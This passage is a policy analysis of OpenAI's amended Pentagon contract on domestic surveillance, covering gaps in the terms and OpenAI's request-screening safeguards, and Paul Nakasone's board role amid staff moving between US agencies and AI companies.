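Those terms were unclear about data that is for sale. An agency could argue that it may lawfully buy people's browsing or location records and that records anyone can buy are not private. AI makes such records much more revealing. If an agency bought the browsing histories of a million people, its analysts could study only a few closely, but a model could write a short profile of each person's health, religion and politics. The NSA had bought records of this kind under Nakasone, so the objection was plausible.

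OpenAI announced an amendment to its Pentagon deal on 2 March. TechRadar reported that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown admitted the original language had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), Altman said the company had been trying to calm the dispute between the government and the AI industry, but that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

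Under the new terms, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department also accepted that this rules out deliberately tracking or monitoring them with personal information it has bought. The amendment answers the objection about purchased data fairly well, but several others remain:

- **Incidental collection.** The ban covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance. An agency that collects foreigners' messages also gets messages from Americans without aiming at them. The blogger Mike Masnick objected that Executive Order 12333, one of the authorities cited in the contract, permits this kind of collection overseas, Fortune (2026) reported.
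- **Changes in the law.** One critic told Fortune that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the government from changing the policies the contract refers to. OpenAI says the contract fixes those laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. In the published extracts, however, only the directive on autonomous weapons has a date. The difference could become important if Congress restores Section 702 with new rules for searches.
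- **Foreigners.** The new terms protect only US persons and nationals.
- **The NSA.** OpenAI says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the company's services. Neither of the two new clauses says so. The CIA and the FBI are outside the department, so the assurance doesn't cover them, and OpenAI could sign a separate agreement with the NSA later.

OpenAI's main answer is that it has safeguards beyond the contract. It runs the models in the cloud, controls the software that screens requests, and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. It could also end the contract if the department broke the terms. These are advantages over a written promise. But screening software could more easily recognise a request to profile a named person than determine whether that person was American, and outsiders can't check how well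 it works on classified systems. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had raised further questions about how far it would go to satisfy the government.

OpenAI's account of the agreement doesn't mention Nakasone. As a director of OpenAI Group, he may well have known about it, and the board may have had to approve it, but the account contains no evidence that he proposed the deal or negotiated its terms. When OpenAI published its principles for national security work in July 2026, it said it had engaged David Kris, a national security expert, to help facilitate the process behind them and give his independent judgment. It didn't mention Nakasone there either.

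The terms also count against the idea that OpenAI appointed Nakasone to serve his old agency. The company announced that the NSA would not use its services under the contract, and it ruled out a use of purchased data similar to the NSA's under him. OpenAI made these changes only after a public outcry, but if it appointed Nakasone to bring in the NSA as a user, he had not yet succeeded.

### Former officials at AI companies

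The best-supported claim is that the appointment normalized moves between government agencies and AI companies. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board a little over four months after he left the NSA. Rob Joyce was already advising the company by then, and OpenAI later hired Dan Driscoll from the Army's top leadership. Anthropic and Amazon had also appointed former officials, so Nakasone's appointment is better described as part of a trend than as its cause.

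The movement of people between government and AI companies could harm the public even if nobody behaves corruptly. An official who hopes to work for an AI company may be less demanding when the agency buys its product. A company that recruits from the agencies may come to see their needs as obvious and privacy advocates' objections as naive. The company and the government could start thinking alike without anyone passing on a secret. Rai reported that when Altman welcomed Driscoll, he spoke of spreading "democratic AI" and strengthening American leadership. Nakasone had similarly said he wanted American companies to lead.

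On the other hand, the people who know most about state hackers have usually worked for a state. If OpenAI refused to appoint them, it would be easier to steal from, including users' conversations. Appointing people from government can also bring in caution, as it did when Paul Christiano joined the committee from the government office that evaluates AI models.

A better response would be to balance Nakasone's experience with that of someone who has made a career in privacy or civil liberties. None of the committee's five members has that background. Such a member could challenge his assumptions about what surveillance is acceptable, just as he can challenge an engineer who says tighter security would take too long.

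His outlook would matter most if the NSA asked OpenAI for the new agreement that the company says it would need. Nakasone would know better than anyone else on the board what the agency could do with a powerful model, and which written limits its lawyers could work around. But he would also be judging a request from an organisation he ran for almost six years, about practices he had publicly defended. The board could ask him to explain the risks and then leave before it voted.
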